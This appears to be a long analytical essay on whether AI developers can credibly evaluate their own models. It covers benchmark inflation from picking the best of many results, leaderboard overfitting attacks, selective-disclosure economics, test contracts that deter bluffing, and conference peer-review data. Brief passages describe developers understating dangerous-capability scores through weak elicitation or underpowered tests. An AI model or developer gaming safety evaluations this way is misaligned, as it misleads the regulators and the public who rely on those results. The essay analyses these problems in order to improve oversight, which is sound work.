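# Whether AI Researchers Can Credibly Judge the Scientific Merit of Their Own Systems

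## What judging an AI system's merit involves, and who does it

The people who build an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually publish the first evaluation of it. They choose and run the tests, pick the rival systems to compare it with, and write the risk assessment. They know the system best, but they also gain the most from a good result. Anyone deciding whether to buy, regulate or build on the system therefore needs to know how far to rely on this self-assessment and what an outside review would add.

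On November 9, 2026, for instance, the AI company Anthropic released a new language model in two versions, one with stronger safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents test scores, scientific achievements and a section on safety on a single page. The company wrote that the model had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. (Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language that lets software called a proof checker verify every step.) Anthropic trained the model, chose which results to publish and wrote the text.

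### Correctness, novelty and importance

The scientific merit of a result depends on whether it is correct, whether it is new and whether it matters. A result can easily have one of these qualities without the others. Fermat's Last Theorem has had an accepted proof since the 1990s, so even a flawless formalization adds nothing to the list of known theorems. Any novelty lies in the speed and in a machine having done the work. Judging the black-hole results means checking that the derivations are correct, that the solutions do not already appear in an older paper, and that physicists have a use for them.

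Each check requires different knowledge. An engineer at the company is well placed to judge whether a test ran properly or whether the answers had leaked into the training data, but may have read very little about black holes and could mistake an old solution for a new one. Importance is even harder to judge, because it depends on what other people will do with the result in the coming years.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) reviews some of the psychological research on when expert judgement deserves trust. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that an expert's intuition is reliable where the field has regularities to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Philip Tetlock found that it tends to fail in long-range political prediction, where these conditions are missing. This suggests that AI developers, even those with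 nothing to gain, would judge correctness fairly well, because bugs often show up within hours, but importance rather badly, because feedback takes years and is hard to separate from the effects of other events.

A safety assessment is also a result, and its merit depends mostly on whether it is correct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, concludes that the model cannot substantially help create novel chemical or biological weapons. Tests of what the model can do bear directly on that claim. The company also rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend, as "low". That rating includes a forecast and a decision about what counts as low, and neither can be checked against a known answer.

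### Accuracy and credibility

A verdict can be right without giving outsiders any reason to believe it. Suppose two companies each correctly report that their model is safe to release. One would have published the opposite finding if the tests had gone badly, while the other would have called its model safe regardless. Only the first company's report gives readers good reason to believe it, and readers usually cannot tell which company is which.

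Goldfarb and colleagues argue that builders "cannot credibly evaluate their own products", for the same reason that companies do not audit their own accounts. They hold this view even though they grant that several AI companies have published sophisticated self-evaluations that are open about their methods. The position is coherent, but its proponents have a stake in it. All five list an affiliation with Forum AI, whose automated evaluation system the paper presents, and the team that built the system also produced the figures for how closely it matches expert opinion. Under their proposed rule, readers should withhold judgement on those figures as well.

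On a softer view, credibility comes in degrees. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because of incidents during cybersecurity tests. A company that wanted only to reassure would be unlikely to have volunteered the change. The admission adds some credibility, though perhaps less than it first seems to, since the company had already disclosed the incidents and the new rating did not stop the release. The same card reports that testing by METR, an outside evaluation group, agreed with Anthropic's view of the model's ability to speed up AI research. A reader who wants more than Anthropic's word for that would need METR's own account of what it tested.

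A credible judge can also be inaccurate. An honest outsider with a week and limited access may miss what an insider would have found on the first day. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted both credibility and accuracy. Some proposed that developers supply the baseline model of a system's risks and that outsiders then validate, challenge or extend it with independent information. When governments set thresholds based on such work, its legitimacy depends on both its technical soundness and whether people see the process as independent and open to challenge.

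### Three kinds of evaluator

In a first-party evaluation, the developer tests its own system. In a commissioned evaluation, an outside body tests the system, but the developer chose that body, pays it or sets the terms of its access. A third-party evaluation comes from an outside body whose selection, pay and right to publish do not depend on the developer.

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) both call contracted testing "second-party", while many other writers call any outside test "third-party". The broader usage obscures who controls the terms of a test. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders typically get access because a leading AI company invites or hires them, and that the company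 controls the terms in both cases. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their laboratories with access like that of employees. This lets evaluators examine far more, but it does not by itself take them out of the commissioned category, and Kalkar and colleagues already report tensions over what the evaluators may publish.

Taking part in a test is different from controlling it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent if the evaluators can choose methods, interpret results and communicate them without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computers. It also requires that they have the capacity to run and repeat the tests and the means to keep going over time. The paper opens with a 2025 exercise by a network of government AI safety institutes. Kenya's institute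 wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and shared authorship of the report, but no document shows that it ran a model.

Evaluators outside the developer can also have a stake in the result. This is a conflict of interest if it could sway their judgment, whether or not it does. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives the example of Scale AI, a data company that ranked models from OpenAI and Cohere while listing both firms as customers.

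### What a test score depends on

Most verdicts on AI systems rest on benchmarks, which compare systems using a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a book by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, reduces the method to splitting the data in two, letting developers do anything they like with the training part, and ranking their models on the test part. The results can affect a good deal of funding. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), a poor showing on a US defence agency's speech benchmark in 1987 helped bring on a 25-year slump in AI funding, and a success on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 helped end it.

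A company could report several different scores for the same model without making any of them up. Suppose a benchmark has 100 broken computer programs and gives one point for each program the model repairs. The model can repair half of the programs it has not seen, but its training data contained solutions to 30 of the 100. It gets those 30 points plus half of the remaining 70, for a score of 65. It would score about 50 on a held-out test set, made of programs that the developer has not seen and cannot train on. The score also depends on the harness, meaning the prompts, tools and code used to run the test. A harness that lets the model run each program and read the error messages might raise the 50 to 60. An engineer might then raise it to 70 by spending a week finding the instructions and number of retries that suit this model best. That last step is elicitation, the work of getting a model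 to show its full ability.

Real scores move in the same way. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) is an outside tester's report on a Google model with adjustable effort levels. On a visual reasoning test called GDP.pdf, the model scored 33.4% at "high" effort and 28.0% at the costlier "xhigh". Its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon, had scored 28.4% at high, so the newer model is either five points better or 0.4 points worse, depending on its effort setting.

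The choice of tasks can matter more than the settings. When Amazon (2026) released Ergo, a downloadable model, it published a table of scores on twelve tests and marked which came from independently run leaderboards and which from its own runs. The closest downloadable rival was Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model. Kimi beat Ergo on eight of the nine public benchmarks, but Ergo won on all three tests that Amazon had made in-house, by 65.4 to 58.6 on the main one.

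Amazon calls its in-house tasks held-out because it kept their data out of training, and believes they are the most objective of the tests. That may be right, since any developer can tune a model to public benchmarks, and the private tasks would expose this if Kimi's makers had done it. But Amazon drew the tasks from its own businesses, and a team that knows what work it cares about tends to build a model that is good at that work, even without cheating. The tasks were hidden from the model but not from the developer, so they are not strictly a held-out test set. To its credit, Amazon published the eight defeats and a much higher score for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (85.3) on Amazon's own main test. The table still can't settle which explanation is correct, because that would require private tasks written by someone else.

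*Data-Centric Governance* (2023) made the general argument some years earlier. Cheating on a properly built car crash test is very difficult, but an AI developer who has the test data can often get a high score simply by training on it. The paper proposed independent "evaluation authorities" that would keep the data to themselves. It also suggested that outside tests would benefit developers by protecting them from deluding themselves.

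### The case for insiders and the case against

Developers have advantages in judging their own systems. They know what went into the training data and where earlier versions failed. They can look inside the model, whereas most outside evaluators, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), can only send in questions and read the answers. Elicitation often takes many rounds of trial and error with a particular model, which is easier for people who work with it every day. A developer can also test before release without exposing trade secrets, and pays less to do so than an outsider who starts from nothing. It is less clear that developers are faster. They can start first, but once a model is public, outsiders far outnumber them, and *FLARE-AI* counts a quick response to new problems among the strengths of third-party work.

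But developers' money and reputation depend on a good result, and people grow attached to something they have spent years making. Developers also control the record. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the leading companies largely decide what gets assessed, who does it, who pays, what the public sees and how to interpret it. A company could run every test properly and still mislead by publishing only the better results.

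The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, took comments from companies, professional bodies and advocacy groups before publishing *Independent Evaluations* (2024). The agency accepted that self-assessment is useful because insiders have access to the relevant material and their methods were then more mature than those of outside auditors. It also acknowledged that forcing companies to publish their internal findings might make them investigate less thoroughly. It still judged self-assessment "unlikely to be sufficient", because organisations may go easier on themselves and public trust depends on independence.

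That position is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. The agency cites comments from technology trade associations, a software company and the US Chamber of Commerce as evidence that internal testing is mature. It cites Trail of Bits, a security firm that sells audits, as evidence that independence is important. Both claims may be true, but neither is based on a measurement of how often self-assessments turn out to be wrong.

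In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo from an Oxford research group, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) separate three jobs: developing a test, running it and interpreting the outcome. A company might develop a test and leave the other two jobs to somebody else, although the jobs can overlap, since interpreting a score can require knowing how the test was developed. To decide who should develop a given test, they use nine criteria in two steps, first asking who is capable of it and then who among the capable is suitable. Expertise, access to the model and cost affect capability, while incentives affect suitability. They see problems with the incentives of outside evaluators as well as those of AI companies, because an evaluator that depends on contracts from AI companies has a reason to keep them happy.

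The memo's most useful idea is that a conflict of interest does less harm where others can check the work. Some tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon need classified information and deep access to the model, and the memo assigns these to government institutes. For tests of how much a model helps people with information that is already public, it recommends paying third parties to develop them and perhaps also requiring companies to develop some, provided that others can verify them. The memo argues from incentives and analogy, and offers no data on how the four arrangements it compares have performed.

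If builders' stake in a system affects their judgment, they should report better results for it than outsiders do. A gap alone would not prove bias, though, because builders may simply be better at elicitation, which means getting the system to show what it can do. On an ordinary test of ability, that skill and self-interest both push the score up. On a test of dangerous abilities, skill still raises the score, but the developer usually benefits from a low one, which careless elicitation can easily produce. A high score from the developer is therefore unusually believable, while a low one needs a closer look.

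Some kinds of evidence bear on the question more directly than others. Formal models of incentives can predict the direction in which a stake should push published results, but not the size of the effect. Surveys and experiments on researchers can show whether people misjudge their own work even when little money is involved. Studies in which builders and outsiders tested the same system come closest to measuring the difference between their judgments, as long as both sides used comparable harnesses. Leaderboard records can reveal selective reporting, where only the favourable results from a larger set are published, and the history of particular benchmarks can show how a developer influenced a test before anyone ran it. Blind grading, in which graders don't know whose work they are judging, removes one source of favouritism. In mathematics, a proof checker can settle whether a proof is correct,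 but people still have to argue about its novelty and importance. Safety claims are the hardest case, because outside reviewers have mostly worked on terms set by the developer, and rules on who may audit whom are only now taking shape.

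## Theory: how incentives and selection shape self-reported results

A developer that publishes only its better results can mislead readers even if it ran every test properly. Simple arithmetic shows by how much.

### Publishing the best of several scores

Suppose a developer has ten variants of a model, made with different prompts or training runs, and each would answer 70% of questions correctly in the long run. The developer tests each one on 500 questions of the same kind. Luck typically moves a score up or down by √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2.05 percentage points (the standard error). Some variants will score 68% and others 72%, even though all ten are equally good.

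The developer then publishes the highest score. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, or about 3.2 points here, so the published score will be about 73%. If tested on 500 new questions, the winning variant will score about 70% on average. Nobody has cheated, and the 73% is an accurate record of one test.

Each extra variant adds less inflation than the one before. Picking the better of two inflates the score by 1.2 points, and picking the best of fifty inflates it by 4.6. A longer test reduces the inflation. With 5,000 questions instead of 500, picking the best of ten inflates the score by only one point.

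This arithmetic assumes that the variants' luck is independent. Usually it isn't, because the variants share most of their training and often answer the same questions, so an easy set of questions raises all their scores. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), which re-examines a comparison of programs that build machine learning models automatically, explains that shared luck cancels out when the developer picks the highest score, because it moves every candidate equally. Only luck specific to each candidate can inflate the winner's score. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75 it halves, and the developer in the example would publish about 71.6%. Shared luck still makes the score wrong, but not in a predictable direction.

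*Winning by Peeking* re-examines a comparison in which a program called Orcetra reported the best of many scores on the test data. On 78% of the datasets, the gap between Orcetra and its best competitor was smaller than the inflation the theory predicts. Reporting the best test score also makes a program appear to benefit more from computing power than it really does, because a longer run produces more candidates to pick from.

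Real variants differ in quality, so picking the highest scorer tends to find a better model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) considers variants of both equal and differing quality in its analysis of companies' private testing on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. In the example above, suppose the variants' true accuracies also vary around 70%, with a standard deviation of 2.05 points. The best of ten scores will then average 74.5%, while the winner's true accuracy will average 72.2%. The developer has found a better model but, on average, overstated its accuracy by more than two points, because the reported score was also used to pick the winner. Reporting the winner's score on a second test, used only for that model, would have avoided this bias.

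In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in eleven downloadable language models. They used software to search for good prompts, then took the best prompt's score on the same maths or law questions used to select it. That score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the search method. Part of this gap is the real advantage of a better prompt, because the reference value describes a rule that chooses among the shortlisted prompts almost at random (a prompt with 40% accuracy gets only about 11% more weight than one with 30%). They also used half the questions to pick the prompt and the other half to score it, averaging over repeated splits. Against that fairer comparison, the winner's score was 0.7 to 0.9 points too high. This is well below the three points of the toy example, but about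 twice the 0.4-point gap between two Gemini models mentioned earlier.

Developers may select favorable results without noticing. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. For most models, the published score was higher than the model's median score across a range of plausible prompts. The paper compares this to p-hacking, in which a scientist tries several analyses and reports the one that worked, and adds that a developer may simply have reported the score from the prompt that did best during development.

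Some evidence also suggests that published scores are not wildly inflated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared estimates of models' general ability from benchmarks on which a leading AI company had published a score at least once with estimates from the remaining benchmarks. It found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for benchmarks or report them strategically. But a comparison between whole sets of benchmarks would probably miss an error of about a point per score, which is what Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest.

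### Reusing a test set

Hiding a test's answers helps less once a developer has taken the test many times. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies competitions on Kaggle, where entrants submit predictions and get a score based on hidden answers. Every score reveals a little about those answers, which entrants can use to design their next submission.

Blum and Hardt showed how far this can go with an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject. For a test made up of yes-or-no questions, the entrant does the following:

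1. Submit many sets of random guesses and note their scores.
2. Keep the sets that scored 50% or better.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

Each kept set matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small gains. With 4,000 hidden answers and 500 random submissions, the vote should score about 58%, compared with about 52.4% for the single best set. On any question that the leaderboard didn't use, the vote is right half the time, because the entrant has learned nothing about the subject.

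For *k* submissions and *n* questions, the error from this attack grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), so quadrupling the submissions doubles the error. Picking the best of *k* fixed candidates produces an error of about √((log *k*)/*n*), which grows far more slowly with *k*. The attack produces more error because it uses feedback from all the scores to build a new submission, rather than using them once to choose among existing candidates.

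As a remedy, Blum and Hardt propose the Ladder, a rule under which the organiser shows an entrant a new score only if it beats that entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The entrant then learns almost nothing from small lucky fluctuations. Because each new score must exceed the last by the margin and none can pass 100%, the entrant can receive only a limited number of them. Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the best score on the board then grows no faster than the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*, apart from constants, so even a very large number of submissions adds little error.

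Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. Reuse of the test set had done little to distort the ordinary leaderboard, and the Ladder barely changed the top ten. The attack is therefore a worst case, and ordinary entrants may cause far less distortion. They suggest this is because people who use the test only to check whether a new entry clearly beats their last one are already following the Ladder's rule.

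Kaggle, however, limits how often people can submit and decides the final ranking on a second set of hidden answers. A company that runs a public benchmark on its own computers faces neither restriction. It can run the test every day for months, and readers of its announcement cannot know *k*.

### Why silence can give a seller away

Readers know that companies like to publish good news, so they may be able to discount it. Economists worked out the conditions for this in the early 1980s. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller of closed boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may state it, hint at it or say nothing, but cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards and enforce a guarantee.

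Suppose buyers first assume that an unlabelled box holds the average number of apples, 50. Every seller with more than 50 then does better by stating the number. Only boxes with 50 or fewer stay unlabelled, so buyers lower their estimate to 25, and sellers with more than 25 label theirs too. The estimate drops to about 12, then 6, and so on until only a seller with an empty box has no reason to label it. Economists call this unravelling. Grossman's buyers skip the intermediate steps and assume the worst consistent with what the seller said, so they take "at least six apples" to mean exactly six.

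The result requires no honesty from the seller beyond not lying, and it holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again. If it carried over to AI, everyone would assume that a company publishing nine out of ten standard test scores had a very bad tenth score, so the company would publish all ten.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion and noted that it requires the buyer to be able to verify both the seller's data and the claim "I have reported everything I know." He then considered a buyer who can take in only *k* of the seller's *N* pieces of data. In the equilibrium he describes, the seller shows the *k* most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one shown.

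A sceptical buyer of this kind has to know *N*. If two equally good models are compared on ten benchmarks (*N* = 10), and each model is equally likely to win each one, the maker of the first model will have at least three wins to report about 95% of the time. A reader who knows about all ten benchmarks learns almost nothing from three wins, but a reader who thinks there were only three believes the model won every one, which luck alone would produce one time in eight.

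Unravelling also requires claims that are easy to check, and checking an AI company's claim can take weeks of work, a copy of its harness and access to a model it may not have released. Grossman treats claims that are hard to verify as a separate case, in which good and bad products sell at the same price unless something else signals quality. A seller can signal quality with a warranty tied to an event that everyone can observe later, such as a car breaking down. An AI company could offer refunds if its model fails to repair an agreed share of software bugs. It is hard to see what warranty could back a claim that a model poses little risk of catastrophe, since few customers would be able to collect compensation after one. Publishing can also help competitors, a problem that *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) discusses for warnings about AI.

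An even bigger obstacle is that outsiders often don't know which tests a company ran. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) summarises a 1985 model by Ronald Dye in which the audience is unsure whether the seller has any evidence at all. A seller with bad evidence can then pass for one with none. Suppose readers think there is an even chance that a developer ran a certain test, and that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Unravelling then stops at about 41. Developers with higher scores publish them, those with lower scores keep quiet, and readers assume that a silent developer's model would score 41 on average. A developer that scored 10 gains 31 points of undeserved credit, while developers that never ran the test are underrated, because their models would have averaged 50. If readers were 90% sure that the developer had run the test, the cut-off would drop to 24.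 A public register of tests, filled in before the results arrive, would push the cut-off towards zero.

Gao's own model deals with large datasets of unknown size. A seller with a lot of unfavourable data can drop observations until the rest looks like a small, complete sample from a better product. Sellers with little data and a good product disclose everything and are still doubted. In AI, this would favour a big company that runs thousands of tests over a small laboratory that publishes the only three it ran.

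Real people are somewhat less suspicious than these ideal buyers. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) ran Milgrom's game as an experiment in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. Senders saw a hidden value and up to 50 noisy signals about it, and could show one or three of the signals to receivers, who had to guess the value. Senders gained from high guesses, and most showed the highest signals they had. A minority held back good signals when the true value was low, apparently because they disliked misleading people. Receivers correctly became more suspicious as the number of available signals rose, but still guessed too high.

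Unlike participants in the experiment, readers of a model announcement don't know how many signals the sender had, so they will probably be fooled more often. Farina and colleagues also consider a rule that forces senders to disclose a fixed number of signals. It would achieve little where senders have many to choose from, since they already disclose the required number and pick flattering ones. By the same reasoning, if a law required AI companies to publish "evaluation results" without specifying which, the companies would mostly publish good ones.

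In theory, full openness also has a drawback, at least in some settings. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) compares secret and observable safety tests when the tester has a lower safety standard than the person who decides whether to keep a product. Secrecy helps the tester only if the decision maker already leans towards keeping the product, and in some of those cases it helps the decision maker too.

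### Tests that only a confident developer would pay for

A regulator can design a test so that developers expect to lose money by bluffing, rather than trying to detect the bluff in their reports. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a drug company that knows its drug doesn't work. A clinical trial costs $10 million, and a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval is worth $100 million, the company can expect to earn $5 million, so it would lose $5 million on average and wouldn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it can expect to earn $50 million, so running the trial would make a profit of $40 million on average.

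The trial is equally strict in both cases, but in the second it attracts companies with useless drugs. Suppose useless drugs outnumber effective ones by twenty to one, and an effective drug passes 80% of the time. Then for every 100 effective drugs, 80 pass, along with 100 of the 2,000 useless ones (5%), so about 56% of the approved drugs don't work.

In general, a developer with a worthless product pays a cost *C* for a chance *α* of winning a prize *R*. It expects to gain *αR* − *C*, so it will stay away if

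*α* < *C*/*R*.

For the billion-dollar drug, *C*/*R* is 1%. A trial that passes only 0.5% of useless drugs would turn the expected $40 million profit back into a $5 million loss.

AI benchmarks look weak by this standard, because running one often costs little compared with what a good score can earn. Suppose a test costs $100,000 and a top result brings in $50 million of business. The false-pass rate would have to be below 0.2% to make an attempt unprofitable for a developer with a worthless system. At the customary 5%, that developer could expect to make $2.4 million from a single attempt. Retaking the test in private makes it much easier to pass than the published version, because ten independent tries at 5% give a 40% chance of at least one pass.

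A regulator often doesn't know *R*, which makes the right pass mark hard to set. Bates and colleagues avoid this problem by tying the size of the reward to the strength of the evidence. They use e-values, numbers calculated from the test data that average at most 1 if the product is worthless but can grow large if it works. The regulator limits the developer's profit to *C* times the e-value, and the developer chooses which e-value to use before the test begins. A worthless product then earns back no more than *C* on average, so a developer who knows the product is worthless can't expect a net gain from testing it.

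A developer with a good product can expect to do much better, and can use its private knowledge to choose the e-value that best suits the product. In the simplest version, it chooses an all-or-nothing bet, which amounts to a conventional test with a false-pass rate of exactly *C*/*R*. The regulator gets the right pass mark without learning *R*. Bates and colleagues prove that contracts of this kind, and only these, give the best worst-case outcome to a regulator who doesn't know what share of products are worthless.

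Their basic contract covers a single test, but a developer that watches results come in could stop testing when they happen to look good. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the contract to deal with this. It replaces the e-value with a running measure of evidence whose average for a worthless product never exceeds 1, no matter when the developer stops. The chance that this measure ever reaches 20 for such a product is then at most 1 in 20, so the regulator can safely promise a payment of up to 20*C* if it does. Chugg and colleagues also mention contracts by Velasevic and colleagues that protect users of an AI service from a provider that secretly switches to a weaker model.

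These results assume that developers know how good their product is. Bates and colleagues call this a major limitation because drug companies seldom know this. A strict test deters a developer that knows its model is weak, but one that sincerely overrates its model will still pay to take the test. The calculation also leaves out lawsuits and loss of reputation, which discourage some bluffing even without a special contract.

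For AI, I would add, the contract needs someone who can withhold the prize.

A drug regulator can keep a drug off the market, but nobody can stop an AI company from announcing a benchmark score. Scientific publishing does have gatekeepers, and a peer review proposal called the Isotonic Mechanism would ask authors to rank their own papers to draw on their private knowledge.

### When a high score costs the developer money

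In all of these examples the developer wants a high score. On a test of dangerous abilities it usually wants a low one, so choosing which result to report lowers the published score. If the developer with ten equal variants reports the lowest score instead of the highest, 70% becomes about 67%. If a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 68% or more, a single honest test would wrongly clear this model about one time in six, while the lowest of ten independent tests would clear it about five times in six.

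Developers also have an incentive to run weak tests for danger, because finding nothing usually counts as a pass, whereas proving that a model is useful requires a test sensitive enough to detect the benefit. If a study comparing people working with and without the model has an 80% chance of detecting a dangerous boost to their abilities, halving the number of participants lowers that chance to about 51%. The smaller study costs less and is more likely to produce the result the company wants. A regulator could reverse this incentive by requiring the developer to show that any boost is below a stated limit, because a small, noisy study would then fail.

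High scores on some tests can both help and hurt a developer. A model that is very good at finding security holes will interest companies that want to fix their software, but it will also worry governments. The developer might want a high score for its sales material and a low one for its risk assessment, so incentives alone do not determine whether the published score will be inflated or understated.

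## Surveys and experiments on researchers' judgement of their own work

Since even a strict test won't deter developers who sincerely overrate their system, it matters how well researchers judge their own work when little money is at stake. The largest body of evidence comes from machine learning conferences, where thousands of authors have assessed their own papers before a committee did. (In computer science, conferences review full papers and publish them, much as journals do in other fields.)

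### What authors expected at NeurIPS 2021

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received 9,034 papers in 2021. Four days after the submission deadline, the organisers asked all authors to estimate the probability that the conference would accept each of their papers, and reminded them that it had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) analysed the 9,907 answers. The median estimate was 70%, but the conference accepted 25.8% of the papers.

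Papers whose authors put the chance of acceptance at 35% or less were accepted about as often as predicted. Above 35%, the estimates had no relation to the outcome, so a paper rated at 90% was no more likely to be accepted than one rated at 50%. More than 5% of answers put the chance at 100%.

Rastogi and colleagues also calculated Brier scores, which average the squared difference between each prediction and the outcome (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection), so lower is better. Authors whom the conference had invited to review scored 0.36, and those invited to supervise reviewers scored 0.33, a difference small enough to be chance. Both groups did better than authors with no such invitation. But copying the 21% from the question into every answer would have scored about 0.20, much better than any of the three groups.

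The survey received only 26.7% of the possible answers, and the authors who responded may have been unusually confident about their papers. But 27% of the answers concerned papers that the conference later accepted, so the respondents were not unusually successful. Some may also have exaggerated in case a reviewer saw their answers, although the organisers had promised confidentiality. Neither problem seems likely to explain a gap of 44 percentage points.

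Authors with several submissions also ranked them by scientific contribution. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher 34% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Co-authors who ranked the same two papers disagreed with each other almost as often, 32% of the time. Since co-authors know the work well and usually share the credit for it, authors' better knowledge of their papers isn't enough to explain their disagreement with reviewers. Co-authors may disagree because each favours the paper they worked on most, or because there is no single correct order. Rastogi and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, but their data are compatible with both.

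Reading the reviews did not reliably lower authors' opinions of their papers. In a follow-up with a lower response rate (12.3%), authors reported a change of opinion in about half the answers. In more than 30% of answers about papers that NeurIPS later rejected, the author reported that the reviews had raised their opinion of the paper.

### How far two committees agree

A committee's decision is a poor measure of a paper's merit if another committee would have decided differently. In 2014 the NeurIPS chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, tested how often this happens by sending about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. They re-examined the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They split on the other 43, or 26%. Two committees choosing at random at the same acceptance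 rate would have split on about 36%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other accepted about half.

The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment on a larger scale. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of papers, and that about half of the accepted papers would again change if the review process were rerun.

These results make the authors' 70% look even less reasonable. A paper that one committee had accepted had only about an even chance of being accepted by the other, and the typical author was more confident than that before any review. Most authors evidently didn't allow for chance in the review process, which they would have needed to do even if they had known exactly how good their papers were.

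The noise also makes the authors' rankings look worse than they are, because some of the 34% disagreement with the committee would have arisen even if every author had known the true order. As a rough estimate from the 2014 figures, if a second committee had to choose between a paper the first had accepted and one it had rejected, it would have chosen the rejected paper about 17% of the time. Authors' rankings therefore predicted decisions better than a coin toss but worse than a second committee would have. This comparison is a little unfair to authors, since two papers by the same person are probably closer in quality than two picked at random.

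After correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share. They also compared the scores with citations seven years later and found no detectable relation among the 414 accepted papers, but did find one among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. This difference may be partly because accepted papers had a narrower range of scores, which makes any relation harder to detect. Still, the authors surveyed in 2021 also recognised poor prospects much better than good ones.

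Conference review may since have become a worse yardstick. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) models the public first-round ratings at ICLR, another leading conference, where the number of reviewed papers grew from 4,833 in 2023 to 40,458 in 2027. In its simulations, repeating the review with new reviewers would have kept 56% of the accepted papers in 2023 and 47% in 2027. Most of the latest drop came from fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale. These are model estimates from first-round ratings, and the paper also promotes a replacement review process that its lead author helped design.

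Reviewers tend to agree more after authors submit a written rebuttal. At ICLR 2025, reviewers raised 30% of ratings after the first round and lowered 1.5%. When Arbuzov and colleagues simulated these changes without adding new information about the papers, agreement rose but the selected papers were worse on average. Real rebuttals can correct mistakes, so the simulation does not prove that they do harm, but it does mean that growing agreement between authors and reviewers is weak evidence that either side is right.

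### Asking for an order instead of a number

Authors who can't estimate a paper's chances well may still know which of their papers is best. In January 2023, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) asked authors to rank their own submissions by quality immediately after the deadline, and told them that their answers would not affect decisions. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports rankings from 1,342 authors, covering 2,592 of the 6,538 submissions.

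The authors' rankings of their own papers had some predictive value. ICML accepted 38% of the papers that authors ranked first and 26% of those they ranked last. But the two groups' average scores before rebuttal differed little, at 4.80 and 4.50 on a ten-point scale.

The survey also asked authors how likely it was that their lowest-ranked paper would score at least as well as their highest-ranked one. The average answer was 36.6%, and it happened for 42.2% of authors. Authors were therefore only slightly overconfident about the order of their own papers, and they seemed well aware that reviewers might disagree with them. In contrast, their answers to the NeurIPS question about the level were too high by a factor of almost three.

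The Isotonic Mechanism, the peer review proposal mentioned earlier, uses the order and ignores the author's opinion of the level. It works as follows:

1. The author ranks their papers from best to worst before seeing any reviews.
2. Reviewers score the papers as usual.
3. The mechanism finds the set of scores that is closest to the reviewers' scores, measured by the sum of squared differences, and that never places a lower-ranked paper above a higher-ranked one.

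Suppose four papers receive scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, and the author ranked the first paper best, then the third, the second and the fourth. In the author's order, the scores are 8, 4, 7 and 3. The 4 and the 7 contradict this ranking, and the smallest change that removes the conflict is to replace both with their average, 5.5. In the original order of the papers, the adjusted scores are 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3.

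The total is 22 before and after. An author can shift points between papers but can't raise their average, so an inflated opinion of their work as a whole has no effect. An author who says all the papers are equally good leaves every score unchanged.

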